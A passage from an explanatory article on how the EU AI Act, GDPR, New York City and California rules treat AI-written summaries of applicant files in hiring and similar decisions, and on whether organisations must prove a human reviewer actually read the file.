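A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which covers automated evaluation of things such as someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour. A summary that says an applicant "has worked in a warehouse since 2021" is probably not profiling, but one that calls them "a capable but abrasive manager" probably is, if the model drew that conclusion itself. It is less clear whether a model is profiling when it only repeats a referee's opinion, as most summaries of references must.

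The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. An example about case summaries would carry more weight than either side's reading of the introductory text.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses in employment, education and asylum were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments had entered into force.

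### American rules on how far people rely on a tool

New York City requires a bias audit of some automated hiring tools. Its rules apply when an employer uses a tool's score, classification or recommendation as the only factor, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A prose summary without such an output probably falls outside the rules, even if the recruiter reads nothing else.

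California's privacy regulations come closer to requiring people to read the file. From 1 January 2027, covered businesses will have extra duties when they use technology to make significant decisions without human involvement, including decisions about hiring and education. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and review the output along with any other relevant information. A recruiter who reads only the summary would have trouble meeting the last condition.

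### Who has to prove that anyone read the file?

None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to prove that a reviewer read the whole file. In court, the applicant usually has to show that something went wrong. This can be difficult, as Canadian applicants found when they tried to blame Chinook for their refusals. McQueen showed that the minister had not read his letters but still lost.

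The GDPR comes closest to requiring proof, because organisations must be able to show that they comply with it. They should also record how far a person was involved in a decision and at what stage, under the European authorities' guidelines. An employer that says Article 22 does not apply because a recruiter makes the decisions should therefore be able to show what the recruiter did.

A signed statement that the recruiter considered everything would be weak evidence, since the courts in the Morgan and McQueen cases declined to take such a statement at face value. A log of the pages the recruiter opened would be stronger evidence, especially if the recruiter also recorded a score and reasons before the summary appeared.
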